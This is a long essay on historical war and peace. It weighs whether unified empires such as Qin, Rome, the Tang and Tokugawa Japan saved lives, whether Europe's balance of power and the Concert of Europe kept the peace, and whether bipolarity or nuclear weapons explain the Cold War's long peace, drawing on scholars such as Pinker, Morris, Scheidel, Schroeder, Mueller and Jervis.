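Between 656 and 221 BC, China was a system of separate territorial states. Hui (2005) argues that it resembled early modern Europe, with frequent wars, shifting alliances and growing bureaucracies, and that neither China's unification nor Europe's continued division was inevitable. Yuri Pines agrees that unity wasn't the obvious result. In *Serving All-under-Heaven*, he describes the states of the Warring States period (453–221 BC) as growing more separate in politics and culture, as European states later did.

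Then Qin conquered all the other states. It had reorganized itself for war, with mass conscription and a government that reached down to the villages. Alliances against it kept falling apart, as similar alliances did in several of the ancient systems covered in Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). From about 268 BC, Qin's stated policy was to attack its rivals' people as well as their territory, so that those rivals couldn't recover.

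The military history website Weapons and Warfare reports that classical texts record more than 1.5 million deaths among Qin's enemies in major battles between 356 and 236 BC. About 400,000 of them supposedly died after a single defeat, at Changping. Ancient writers liked large round numbers, so the real total for these battles may be much lower. But the recorded total also leaves out Qin's own losses, civilians who starved, and the wars that the other states fought among themselves.

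Qin's victory didn't bring lasting peace. The dynasty fell after about fifteen years, and civil war followed until the Han dynasty reunited China in 202 BC. The Han then held the country together for around two centuries before the next major breakdown.

Rome took much longer to build its empire. It destroyed Carthage in 146 BC after three wars, and Plutarch claimed that Julius Caesar's campaigns in Gaul killed a million people and enslaved another million. Most historians distrust those numbers but agree that the conquest was extremely bloody. From about 27 BC to AD 180, people in much of the Mediterranean interior lived their whole lives without seeing a war. Exceptions included the civil war of AD 69 and the Jewish revolts, and the army kept fighting on the frontiers.

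Japan probably benefited most from unification. Anderson has collected 2,889 battles inside the country between 1467 and 1600, more than 20 a year, when regional lords fought for land and then for the whole country. Fettweis's *Early Modern War Dataset 1.0* lists the fighting from 1500 to 1589 as one extended conflict. Both can be correct, but the difference shows how little a raw count of "wars" can mean.

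The Tokugawa family won control in 1600 and finally defeated its main rivals in 1615. Apart from a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, Japan then had no large war for about 250 years. The Tokugawa let the other lords keep more than 200 domains with their own warriors, but made them spend much of their time in the capital, Edo, and keep their families there as hostages. When the regime fell in 1868, the civil war killed perhaps ten thousand people, very few for the collapse of an empire.

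It helped that Japan was a group of islands and didn't need a huge frontier army. But unification didn't end the violence right away. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled just before the Tokugawa, sent his armies to Korea two years after he finished unifying the country. This was the largest war among the four East Asian states in Kang's count, and it began with an army that unification had left without enemies at home.

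### What it cost when they failed

Rome never found a reliable way to choose an emperor. The frontier armies that kept invaders out were also strong enough to put their own commanders on the throne. Between 235 and 284 the empire had more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently. Gaul and much of the east broke away for a time, and foreign enemies raided provinces whose garrisons had left to fight other Romans.

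The Tang dynasty in China had the same problem. To defend the north, the court gave a general of nomadic origin, An Lushan, command of three frontier armies. He turned them on the emperor in 755 and captured both capitals. The war lasted until 763.

Tang officials registered about 53 million people just before the An Lushan rebellion and about 17 million in 764. Some popular accounts treat the difference of 36 million as a death toll, and in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) Steven Pinker ranked the war as the worst atrocity in history relative to world population.

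But these registers were tax records. A household appeared in them only if it survived and lived where officials still worked for the court and counted people. The war wrecked much of that system. Former rebel commanders kept provinces in the northeast and sent the court neither taxes nor population figures. Many people fled south and became tenants on large estates, whose owners had good reason to hide them. Even in 807, a chief minister reported that 71 prefectures had sent in no household figures.

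If the war killed 10 percent of the registered population, 5.3 million people died and the new register covered 36 percent of the 47.7 million survivors. If it killed a quarter, about 13 million died and the register covered 43 percent of the survivors. Either coverage rate is believable for a government that had lost control of so much of the country. The 36 million people missing from the new register could all have died only if officials in a half-ruined state had found every survivor.

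Matthew White, who compiles death tolls of historical atrocities, settled on an estimate of 13 million deaths. Nobody can confirm that figure from the registers, but even five million would make this one of the deadliest wars before the twentieth century.

The Taiping Rebellion, eleven centuries later, is better documented. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the civil service examinations and came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers captured Nanjing in 1853 and made it the capital of a rival state. Hong and the Qing emperor each claimed all of China, which left them almost nothing to negotiate over. Their armies fought back and forth across some of the world's richest and most crowded farmland.

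The usual estimate of 20 to 30 million dead in the Taiping Rebellion is about 5 to 7 percent of China's population at the time. The Thirty Years' War killed far fewer people, but it may have killed a fifth or more of the population of the Holy Roman Empire. China's wars look worse than Europe's partly because China had so many people, and its population grew that large partly because the country was unified.

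The Qing court defeated the Taiping Rebellion only by letting provincial officials raise their own armies. After the dynasty fell in 1912, commanders with regional armies fought each other for control of China.

### Did conquest make people safer?

The historian Ian Morris thinks that the wars that built empires eventually made violent death less common. In *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), he estimates that 10 to 20 percent of people in Stone Age societies died violently. He puts the share at perhaps 2 to 5 percent in ancient empires such as Rome and Han China, and at 1 to 2 percent in the twentieth century, even with two world wars.

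Morris argues that the winners of wars absorbed the losers into larger societies. The rulers of these societies wanted subjects who farmed and paid taxes, so they suppressed feuds, robbery and private wars. He accepts that this was a horrible way to create peace, but thinks people hardly ever gave up their independence unless forced.

Archaeologists and anthropologists disagree about his starting figure. It comes from excavated graves and from studies of recent small societies, and neither is a random sample of prehistoric people. Sites with spectacular evidence of violence attract attention, and many of the recent societies had already felt the effects of traders, settlers and modern weapons.

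Morris also says that some wars did the opposite and broke large societies into smaller, more dangerous ones, especially between about AD 200 and 1400. That's a reasonable reading of the period, but because his theory allows for both outcomes, it's hard to use it to predict whether the next conquest will be worth it.

Even if all his numbers are right, they mostly show that living under a government is safer than living without one, but they don't show that one empire is safer than several well-run kingdoms. The low rate for the twentieth century comes from a world with dozens of independent states.

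In *Escape from Rome* (2019), by contrast, the historian of Rome Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited enormously because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. Competing rulers needed money, ships and new technology, so they had to make deals with the people who could supply them. An inventor or dissident who fell out with one government could move to another. Scheidel thinks this competition eventually led to modern economic growth, science and representative government, though he accepts that it also brought nearly constant war.

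Dincecco and Wang's model describes part of this mechanism. A ruler who needs taxes for defence can take them by force or offer political rights in return. The ruler has to bargain if wealthy subjects can easily leave for a neighbouring state and enemies threaten from several sides. A Chinese emperor's subjects had nowhere else to go, so he could raise taxes without giving up any control. On this account, war helped create parliaments in Europe but strengthened autocracy in China.

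The obvious objection to Scheidel is that Rome fell in the fifth century and industrial growth began only in the eighteenth, a long delay if the first led to the second. India was also divided for much of its history and had no industrial revolution. Kenneth Pomeranz found that parts of China were about as developed as parts of Europe until the mid-1700s, and he explains Europe's later lead largely by its coal and colonies. Scheidel can answer that division was necessary but not sufficient, which is plausible but difficult to test with Europe as the only example.

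The competition he credits with Europe's progress also improved guns, warships and the ability to borrow for war. Europeans used these advantages to conquer much of the rest of the world, so a count of battles in Europe leaves out many of the people who suffered for that progress in Africa, Asia and the Americas.

### Did unity save lives on balance?

Suppose a divided continent loses 50,000 people a year to constant wars. A unified empire with the same population loses only 10,000 a year, but occasionally it breaks down and 10 million people die. Unity saves 40,000 lives a year, so it takes 250 years of unity to offset one breakdown. It would take 125 years if the breakdown killed 5 million people, and 500 years if it killed 20 million.

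The numbers above are invented, but the lengths of time are realistic. The Tang dynasty lasted 289 years, the Ming 276 and the Qing 268. Both the Tang and the Qing suffered an enormous civil war long before they fell, and then more fighting at the end. Over those intervals, unity could have either saved lives or increased deaths, depending on death tolls that historians can't estimate to within a factor of two.

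It's also unclear which wars to blame on unity. The Manchu conquest ended one empire and created the next. Someone who favours empires can blame it on a collapse that better government would have avoided, while a critic can say it happened because there was an imperial throne to fight over. Comparing unified China with China in its divided periods would be a fairer test because it would hold the geography fixed. But the population registers break down in the divided periods, for the same reasons as after the An Lushan war.

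The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that unified empires reduced total deaths. They did greatly reduce wars between the states they absorbed, and they often gave people in the interior several generations of peace. In China before the industrial age, the trade-off seems to have been rarer but much larger disasters. Tokugawa Japan avoided such disasters, so they weren't inevitable, but Japan was smaller and surrounded by sea.

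The contrast with Europe disappears after 1914. The two world wars killed more than 70 million people, and the first began among Europe's divided states. Before they had railways, factories and mass conscription, those states had fought smaller wars for centuries without killing nearly as many people.

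## Has a balance among several powers kept the peace?

No European state ever conquered all the others. Statesmen and scholars have often credited the balance of power with preventing this, and many have also credited it with keeping the peace. Europe's record is much better on preventing such a conquest than on keeping the peace.

The term "balance of power" is ambiguous. In 1953 the political scientist Ernst Haas found eight different meanings of it, and a century earlier the British politician Richard Cobden had dismissed it as "a chimera". Kaufman and colleagues cite both complaints and settle on one testable claim, that when a state threatens to dominate the others, the other leading states act to stop it, so no state dominates for long. They leave the question of whether this keeps the peace to what they call an entirely different literature.

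### How balancing is supposed to work

When one state grows strong enough to threaten its neighbours, they can raise more troops and taxes or copy whatever made it strong. Political scientists call this internal balancing. The neighbours can also form an alliance, which is called external balancing. If the threatening state sees that it would have to fight all of them at once, it may decide not to attack. If it attacks anyway, the allies fight until they have taken back what it conquered. They often leave the defeated state intact because they may need its help against the next threat.

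Balancing prevents war only if the threatening state backs down. Otherwise, the other states must fight to prevent conquest, possibly in an enormous war. By the standard of balance-of-power theory, balancing could succeed completely on a continent that had a general war in every generation, as long as no state ended up ruling the others.

Theorists expect some states to balance more readily than others. Neighbours have the most to fear and can fight close to home. A strong state can hope to affect the result, while a very weak one that resists may lose its independence without changing it.

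### How it goes wrong

Suppose states B and C both face a stronger state A. If they fight A together, each loses 10,000 soldiers. If only one of them fights, it loses 40,000 and the other loses none. If neither fights, A conquers both, which is the worst result for each. Each would most like the other to fight alone, so both may wait too long and be conquered. Political scientists call leaving the fighting to another state buck-passing.

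The best-known example is the 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union together had far more resources than Germany, but each hoped that others would do most of the fighting. In August 1939 the Soviet Union made a deal with Germany and soon took half of Poland. This was a second kind of failure, called bandwagoning, in which a state joins the stronger side out of fear or for a share of the gains. A conqueror can encourage bandwagoning by offering each possible opponent something in return for staying out of the war.

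Governments also misjudge who is dangerous. In 201–200 BC, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against the king of Macedon, who was closer and looked like the greater threat. Rome beat him, and within about sixty years it controlled Greece. Arming at home is also difficult, because reforms that strengthen a state usually take money or privileges from powerful people inside it.

### The eighteenth century

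The War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714) began after a grandson of Louis XIV of France inherited the Spanish throne. A coalition fought for more than a decade to stop one king from ruling both countries. It achieved its main aim. The grandson kept Spain but gave up his claim to France, and the peace treaties cited the balance of power as a reason for keeping the crowns separate. By some counts, the war killed more than a million soldiers.

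Wars like this were common. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) used data from the political scientist Jack Levy to compare the period before the French Revolution with the century after Napoleon. The deaths in the table are battle deaths among the great powers' own forces.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 | 18 |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 | 4 |
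| Such wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average deaths in a war involving a great power | 152,000 | 38,620 |
| Median deaths in a war involving a great power | 23,500 | 5,800 |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |

Europe had several great powers in both periods, and no state ruled the continent in either. So having several powers can't by itself explain why the later period was so much more peaceful.

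The idea of balance even gave eighteenth-century governments reasons to fight. If one state gained a province, its rivals demanded something of equal value, and sometimes they took it from a weaker neighbour. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland, a large European state, among themselves without going to war with each other. Historians also doubt that the balance of power guided these governments, since it was a convenient excuse. Frederick II of Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740 because Austria looked weak.

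Coalitions may not be the only reason the other states survived. Fearon points out that improved fortresses made invasions very slow. An army that marched past a fortress left its supply line exposed, while besieging one could take most of a year. Frederick wrote that even a very successful ruler could expect to gain little more than a small frontier town. A state might therefore survive a war with a stronger neighbour even if its allies did very little.

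### The coalitions against Napoleon

Revolutionary France was much more dangerous. It conscripted mass armies that its neighbours couldn't match at first, and by 1797 it controlled the Low Countries and much of northern Italy. Napoleon then used these armies to win wars in a single campaign.

In 1996 the political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued that the other powers failed to balance against Napoleon. France's enemies together had far greater resources, and the threat was obvious. But Rosecrance and Lo held that the other powers gave in to him, avoided him or joined him until 1813, after he had lost an army in Russia.

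The order of events gives them a good deal of support. Prussia made peace with France in 1795 and stayed out of the wars for eleven years, so it was neutral when Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in 1805. Prussia fought him the next year and lost, while Austria stayed out. Russia became his ally in 1807 and so did not help Austria in 1809. In 1812 both Austria and Prussia sent troops to join his invasion of Russia.

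Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replies that this misreads what the governments wanted. By his count, Britain led five coalitions against France between 1793 and 1815 and paid for much of the fighting. He thinks other states sided with France mostly after it had beaten or threatened them. France's enemies also had trouble using their larger resources, because they had old quarrels with each other, while France had a single government and short routes between fronts.

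Whiteneck is probably right about the motives. But even governments that wanted to stop Napoleon gave him the chance to beat them when they fought him one or two at a time.

The last coalitions against Napoleon, unlike the earlier ones, dealt directly with buck-passing. In March 1814 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia signed a treaty at Chaumont in which each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain also promised five million pounds in subsidies. Each government now knew what the others had promised to contribute. Napoleon abdicated the following month, and the allies beat him again when he returned in 1815.

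The coalitions prevented France from conquering Europe, but it took them more than twenty years, and the wars killed several million people.

### The peace after 1815

No great power fought another in Europe from 1815 until 1854. The victors over Napoleon let France keep roughly its old borders, agreed to hold regular meetings, and admitted France to them in 1818. Historians call this arrangement the Concert of Europe.

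The five great powers came to accept that they should manage Europe's crises together, as the Security History Network (2019) explains. The theorist Hedley Bull called this a "custodial duty" that they claimed over the rest of the continent. A government was expected to consult the others before it acted, and no great power was supposed to take European territory without their consent.

Belgium shows how this worked. In 1830 the Belgians rebelled against their Dutch king. The Russian tsar wanted to help the king, and many people in France wanted to bring Belgium under French control. Either could have started a general war. Prussia wouldn't join a coalition with Russia, and without Prussia the Russian army had no way to reach the west. Ambassadors of the five powers met in London and agreed that Belgium should be independent and neutral. When the Belgian throne was offered to the French king's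 son, the king turned it down. When the Dutch invaded in 1831, a French army drove them back and went home. All five powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839.

Members of the Concert used force against people who tried to change their own governments. With the approval of most of the other powers, Austrian troops crushed a revolution in Naples in 1821, and French troops restored the Spanish king's absolute rule in 1823.

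The American historian Paul Schroeder disagreed with earlier historians, who treated these decades as the best example of a working balance of power. In *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (1992), he argued that Britain and Russia were stronger than the other three powers and much harder to attack. Austria, Prussia and France couldn't have balanced against them in the most important crises, and when Britain and Russia agreed, they settled the matter. He called this a dual hegemony, with Britain leading in the west and Russia in the east. The others tolerated it because the two leaders rarely used their power and left them smaller areas of influence. He also thought that governments had learned from the wars to restrain themselves and respect treaties.

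Gruner (1992) defended a version of the older view, arguing that the Vienna settlement had created a reformed balance among several powers, with built-in checks on each, and that its designers never meant a few great powers to dominate. The political scientist Robert Jervis put more weight on deliberate management by governments that knew how destructive another general war would be.

The negotiations in Vienna provide good evidence for balance, because governments were still willing to combine against a threat. Russia wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. In January 1815 Britain, Austria and France signed a secret treaty promising to fight together against them if necessary, even though France had been the common enemy nine months earlier. Prussia settled for about two-fifths of Saxony.

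But Schroeder is persuasive about the decades that followed. It is hard to see who could have stopped a Russian attack on Austria in the 1820s, since the British army was small and far away. The peace seems to have depended on Russia's restraint as well as on other powers' ability to resist Russia. If so, two very strong powers were partly responsible for Europe's most peaceful decades under several great powers, and those decades are weaker evidence for dispersed power than the number of great powers would suggest.

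Fearon suggests another reason for the calm, compatible with Schroeder's. After the French Revolution, a king's own subjects could easily overthrow him if he lost a war. Napoleon had also shown that a war could end with an enemy army in the capital. Fearon uses a small calculation to show why rulers would find this kind of war less attractive. He assumes that a ruler fears losing his last province more than he hopes to gain another, and represents this by valuing each outcome at the square root of the share of territory the ruler ends up with.

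Suppose a ruler values territory at the square root of the share he holds. A war that is equally likely to leave him with all of the territory or none is worth (1 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.5, to him. A peaceful settlement that gave him a quarter of the territory would be worth the same, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. If a stalemate that leaves him with half is as likely as total victory or total defeat, he still ends up with half on average, but the value of war rises to about 0.57. He would then want about 32 percent of the territory to stay at peace. Rulers should therefore accept worse terms to avoid a decisive war than an indecisive one, so there are more settlements that both sides prefer to fighting when war would be decisive.

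The explanation fits the years after 1815 well. It fits 1914 less well, because several monarchs risked their thrones by going to war, and three lost them.

### Why the Concert failed

By the early 1850s fewer governments were content with the settlement of 1815. The revolutions of 1848 had removed some of the men who ran the Concert of Europe, and the new French emperor, Napoleon III, wanted to revise the treaties made after his uncle's defeat.

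In 1853 Russia demanded a right to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire and occupied two Ottoman provinces on the Danube. Diplomats from the other four great powers met in Vienna and drafted a compromise. Russia accepted it, but the Ottomans asked for changes. A leaked Russian document then showed that Russia thought the compromise gave it most of what it wanted, and Britain and France withdrew their support for the plan. The Ottomans declared war in October. Britain and France entered the war on the Ottoman side in March 1854, and the Crimean War killed several hundred thousand people, mostly through disease.

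The Crimean War fits both accounts of the Concert. In Schroeder's account, the two leading powers were Britain and Russia, and they had fallen out, so they could no longer settle the matter between them. Supporters of the balance-of-power account can argue that Britain and France combined to stop Russia from expanding, and succeeded. On that reading, the balance worked as intended, but the result was the first war between great powers in almost forty years.

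The peace terms also made later wars easier to start. Russia lost the right to keep warships on the Black Sea and so wanted to overturn the settlement it had once defended. It also resented Austria, which had threatened to join Russia's enemies even though Russian troops had rescued the Austrian emperor from a Hungarian revolt in 1849. Russia did not help Austria in its wars of 1859 and 1866. Prussia could therefore defeat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and create the strongest state on the continent, without facing a coalition of great powers.

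### The alliances of 1914

After 1871 the great powers of Europe again avoided fighting each other on the continent, this time for 43 years. Germany allied with Austria-Hungary in 1879, and Italy joined them in 1882. France and Russia formed an alliance in the early 1890s, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with both by 1907. In theory this was a good example of balancing, because each coalition was strong enough to make attacking it very dangerous.

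On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia mobilized its army to protect Serbia. Germany's war plan was to defeat France before Russia was ready, so Germany declared war on both and invaded Belgium to reach France. Britain then entered the war, citing the 1839 treaty that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Within six weeks of the assassination, five great powers were fighting.

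The alliances spread the war in 1914 because each government thought it couldn't do without its partner. If Germany let Russia crush Austria-Hungary, it would face France and Russia alone. France feared that it would face Germany alone if Russia were defeated. Political scientists call this chain-ganging, after prisoners who are chained together and have to follow if one of them runs. Several states committed themselves too much to their allies, which is roughly the opposite of the buck-passing of the 1930s, when states committed themselves too little to possible allies.

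The alliances were also a poor deterrent because nobody could be sure who would fight. German leaders hoped until late in the crisis that Britain would stay out. Italy stayed out at first, then joined the other side in 1915. German leaders also feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight.

Still, alliances alone can't explain the war. Much the same alliances existed in 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Russia backed down. During the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, ambassadors met in London and kept the great powers out of the fighting, much as they had over Belgium. Levy and Mulligan (2021) note that after a century of research, scholars remain deeply divided over why war came in 1914. Many think underlying causes had made it very likely, while others give more weight to what a few people decided that July.

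According to RAND, an American research organization, Woodrow Wilson wanted the League of Nations to be the opposite of the Concert. Franklin Roosevelt, however, used the Concert as a guide when he planned the group of great powers that became the United Nations.

### Does equal strength prevent war?

The two sides in 1914 were fairly evenly matched, and many people had expected that to keep the peace, because neither side would dare to start a war it couldn't be sure of winning. In *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, Moul (1985) tests the opposite idea, expecting great powers that geography doesn't keep apart to fight as they approach parity. Moul reasons that because nobody can measure power exactly, two governments of nearly equal strength can both believe they would win. If one is clearly stronger, the weaker one gives way, as in Gilpin's account of prestige.

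European great powers fought six wars against each other in his period: four between 1853 and 1871, and the two world wars. In his figures, which are based on a version of the Correlates of War index, Prussia scored 6.4 and Austria 9.8 in 1860, for example, so Prussia had about 65 percent of Austria's power. By 1865 the scores were 8.9 and 9.4, or about 95 percent, and the two went to war the next year.

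But Prussia had already reached 95 percent in 1861, and no war followed. The scores also didn't predict the winner, since Austria was slightly ahead and lost in seven weeks. This supports Moul's point that power is hard to measure, but it also makes his own measure less convincing. For the Crimean War, he had to adjust for the distance British and French troops travelled, and he calls the resulting ratio of 1.22 arbitrary but reasonable. With only six wars, a few choices like that could change the result.

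Other researchers haven't settled the matter. Moul's later article, *Measuring the ‘balances of power’* (1989), notes that each side can now cite quantitative studies, where it once relied on anecdotes. Researchers still disagree mainly about whether uncertainty over who would win makes governments cautious or reckless.

Even if Moul is right, a balance of power could still keep the peace, because it requires only that an aggressor's opponents together be strong enough to beat it, not that states be equal. His reasoning suggests that the opponents should be much stronger than the aggressor, and that the aggressor should know it. The four allies of 1814 met the first condition and their treaty helped with the second, while the two alliances of 1914 met neither.

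### When states have balanced

Jack Levy and William Thompson studied alliances among Europe's great powers from 1495 to 1999. They found that the other powers tended to form a coalition against the strongest land power once it held about a third or more of the great powers' military strength, but usually not before. This threshold helps explain why no coalition formed against Prussia in the 1860s, when it was still one of several middling powers.

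Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found a very different pattern for the leading sea powers. As the leading sea power grew stronger, coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and other states allied with it more often than against it. They think this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets, while a neighbor with a strong army may want territory. Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1991 could therefore be very powerful without driving the other great powers into a hostile alliance.

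This undermines a common prediction that rivals will always oppose a dominant state. It also means balancing offers little protection against a powerful state that others don't see as a threat to their territory. Britain defeated China and conquered India in this period, and neither could count on a European coalition to stop Britain.

The record is even worse outside modern Europe. Most theories of balance had come from modern European history, so Kaufman and colleagues brought together eight case studies to see whether the same thing happened elsewhere. The cases included ancient India, the Greek city-states and the empires of the Americas before and after European conquest. One state came to dominate "over and over again".

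Assyria was a kingdom in what is now northern Iraq. In 853 BC a coalition of about a dozen kings fought its army at Qarqar in Syria and seems to have stopped it for a while. But the coalition didn't last. About 120 years later the king of Judah, under attack from Israel and Damascus, asked Assyria for help. Assyria destroyed both his enemies and made Judah pay tribute, and by the middle of the seventh century BC it had also conquered Egypt.

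The introduction to these studies suggests several reasons why conquerors succeeded. Some learned to govern distant provinces, so each conquest gave them more taxes and soldiers for the next. Once an empire was much larger than any of its neighbours, only a lasting coalition of small states could contain it, and the empire could bribe the coalition's members one by one. Ideas may also have mattered, since European governments came to think of a balance as desirable, while people in some other regions expected a single ruler to stand above the rest.

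The eight cases aren't a random sample of history, and they include some of the most famous empires, but they are enough to show that balancing isn't a law of politics. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarizes a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. The evidence might be consistent with a weaker version, in which states care about relative power but nobody can predict from this whether a balance will result.

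Europe may have escaped domination by a single state partly because outside powers intervened. The German historian Ludwig Dehio argued that whenever one state came close to dominating the continent, powers at its edges or overseas joined the fight against it and changed the outcome. Britain and Russia did this against Napoleon. The United States did it in both world wars, and in the second the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany on land. Both countries were the leading powers when that war ended.

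## Did two nuclear superpowers keep the peace, or did the weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union, the two strongest countries after 1945, were rivals for more than forty years and never went to war with each other. Some scholars think the world was safer because it had only two leading powers. Others credit nuclear weapons, and a few think the peace would have lasted without them.

### Two powers or many

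Political scientists were arguing about the safest number of powers before the Cold War had lasted long enough to provide much evidence. In a 1964 article, Waltz argued for two, because each then knows which rival to watch and neither can leave the fighting to somebody else. Two powers also depend less on their allies. The United States lost China as an ally when the Communists won there in 1949, and the Soviet Union lost it about ten years later. Neither loss changed the balance enough to start a war between the superpowers. In 1914, by contrast, France didn't think it could survive the defeat of Russia.

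Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued the opposite, that wars should become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grows. Part of their argument is arithmetic. N states form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so two states have one relationship to manage and five have ten. With five powers, a government that divides its attention equally among its four rivals can give each only a quarter. If a quarrel needs, say, 30 percent of a government's attention before it can turn into a war, that is too little for a war to start, whereas two powers can give each other their full attention.

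According to Haas (1970), Deutsch and Singer also thought alliances were most likely to cut across each other in a world with many powers, where a state's opponent on one issue may be its partner on another.

The arithmetic can also support Waltz, because a war could start in any of the ten relationships. Governments also don't divide their attention equally, and in the July 1914 crisis they concentrated on the few rivals they might have to fight. Deutsch and Singer themselves doubted that a system of many powers could last forever, since states drop out over time, but they thought two tight blocs were more dangerous. They also say in a footnote that their argument leaves out radical changes in weapons, which makes it hard to apply to their own time.

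*Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) describes a conflict between traditional theory, which held that many powers were safer than two, and arms-control theory, which held that each additional nuclear power made the world more dangerous.

### Causes that arrived together

It is hard to tell from the years after 1945 whether bipolarity kept the peace, because other things had changed too. Nuclear weapons, American promises to defend Western Europe and Japan, and fresh memories of World War II could all have discouraged another world war.

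The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period "the long peace" in 1986. He credited it partly to bipolarity and nuclear weapons, but also to the distance between the superpowers and their slight dependence on each other for trade. He also pointed to reconnaissance satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles and made a surprise attack harder to prepare. And he thought both governments had come to care more about survival than about spreading their ideologies, which Vandenbroeck describes as Gaddis's third stabilizing force, alongside deterrence and reconnaissance. History News Network's *The Myth of the Liberal Order* quotes Gaddis's remark that the postwar nations "lucked into" the arrangement.

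Gaddis knew that calling these decades peaceful would sound strange to people in Korea or Vietnam. As an article on E-International Relations explains, he meant that the international system was stable, not that violence had stopped.

*The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) challenges the premise that the great powers stayed at peace after 1945. American, British and French troops fought Chinese troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and the Correlates of War Project lists China as a major power from 1950. If that classification is right, great powers were at war with each other only five years after 1945. The paper also questions whether the peace was as statistically unusual as other scholars had claimed. Even the superpowers exchanged fire in Korea, where Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Both governments kept quiet about it, which shows how much they wanted to avoid a larger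 war.

Other periods help somewhat to separate the causes. Athens and Sparta led two opposing blocs in ancient Greece and fought each other for most of the years from 431 to 404 BC. Rome and Carthage were the two strongest states in the western Mediterranean when they began the first of their three wars. Having two leading powers doesn't prevent war by itself, though we can't infer much from either case about countries an ocean apart.

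The end of the Cold War provided another test, since one superpower collapsed while the weapons remained. *Back to the Future* (Mearsheimer, 1990) predicted that major crises and war in Europe would become much more likely if several powers replaced the two blocs. Wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine followed, but no two great powers have fought each other directly in Europe. This counts against bipolarity as the main explanation for the long peace, though not decisively, because the United States stayed in Europe and was for a time far stronger than any other country.

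### Would peace have lasted without the bomb?

The political scientist John Mueller thinks peace would have held without nuclear weapons. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that people who credit the bomb with preventing a third world war have to assume that one would otherwise have happened, and he saw little reason to assume that.

The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, mostly without nuclear weapons, and everyone who might start another world war remembered it. Mueller admits that memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second, but he says the countries that wanted to avoid a repetition were not the ones that started it. After 1945, the only two states capable of starting a world war were the main winners of the last one, and each was fairly satisfied with the large sphere it controlled. Soviet leaders hoped for revolution abroad,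 but their doctrine favoured subversion and local uprisings over an invasion that could destroy their own regime.

Mueller argues that even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilizing its factories behind two oceans and fighting back, as it had done after 1941. Stalin knew what those factories could produce, because the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots during the war. Mueller compared conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor and nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth, and wrote that someone who is reasonably happy with life won't do either.

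Robert Jervis answered him in the same issue of the journal with *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. Jervis agreed that an ordinary world war would be terrible, but said that a nuclear one differs in ways that affect decisions. One side can hope to win an ordinary war. The regimes that started the Second World War fell, but Britain was better off than if it had given in to Hitler, and the Soviet Union ended up with more influence than before. In an all-out nuclear war, both sides would lose almost everything.

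Speed also matters, because nuclear weapons could do that much damage within hours. An ordinary war takes years to do it, which gives a government time to offer terms when its losses become too high.

Jervis also doubted that everyone would expect a long war of attrition. Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940, and Israel beat three neighbours in six days in 1967. For years, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union could conquer Western Europe quickly. Without nuclear weapons, generals on both sides would have kept looking for a plan to win fast, and might eventually have found a convincing one.

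Mueller is more persuasive about the late 1940s than about later decades. The Soviet Union had a famine in 1946 and 1947, and much of its western territory was in ruins. George Kennan, the American diplomat who designed the policy of containment, said he had never believed that the Soviets wanted to invade Western Europe. But contentment and memories of war can fade. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had recovered, and a new generation was serving in its army. Nuclear weapons may have mattered mainly as insurance against a Soviet or American leader less cautious than those who governed.

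### The American monopoly

For four years, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. It used two against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union first tested one on August 29, 1949. If a monopoly on a weapon could guarantee a government's security or let it impose a peace, there should be evidence of it in these years.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. According to the historian David Rosenberg, the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about thirty bombers could carry them. The secrecy was so strict that military planners didn't know any of this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan for bombing the Soviet Union that assumed a large supply of bombs when the United States had nine.

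Even a large supply of atomic bombs might not have been enough. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes an official American study from May 1949 that concluded atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that followed assumed that the Soviet army would take most of Western Europe anyway. The Americans and British would try to hold Britain and North Africa, bomb Soviet targets from there, and fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944.

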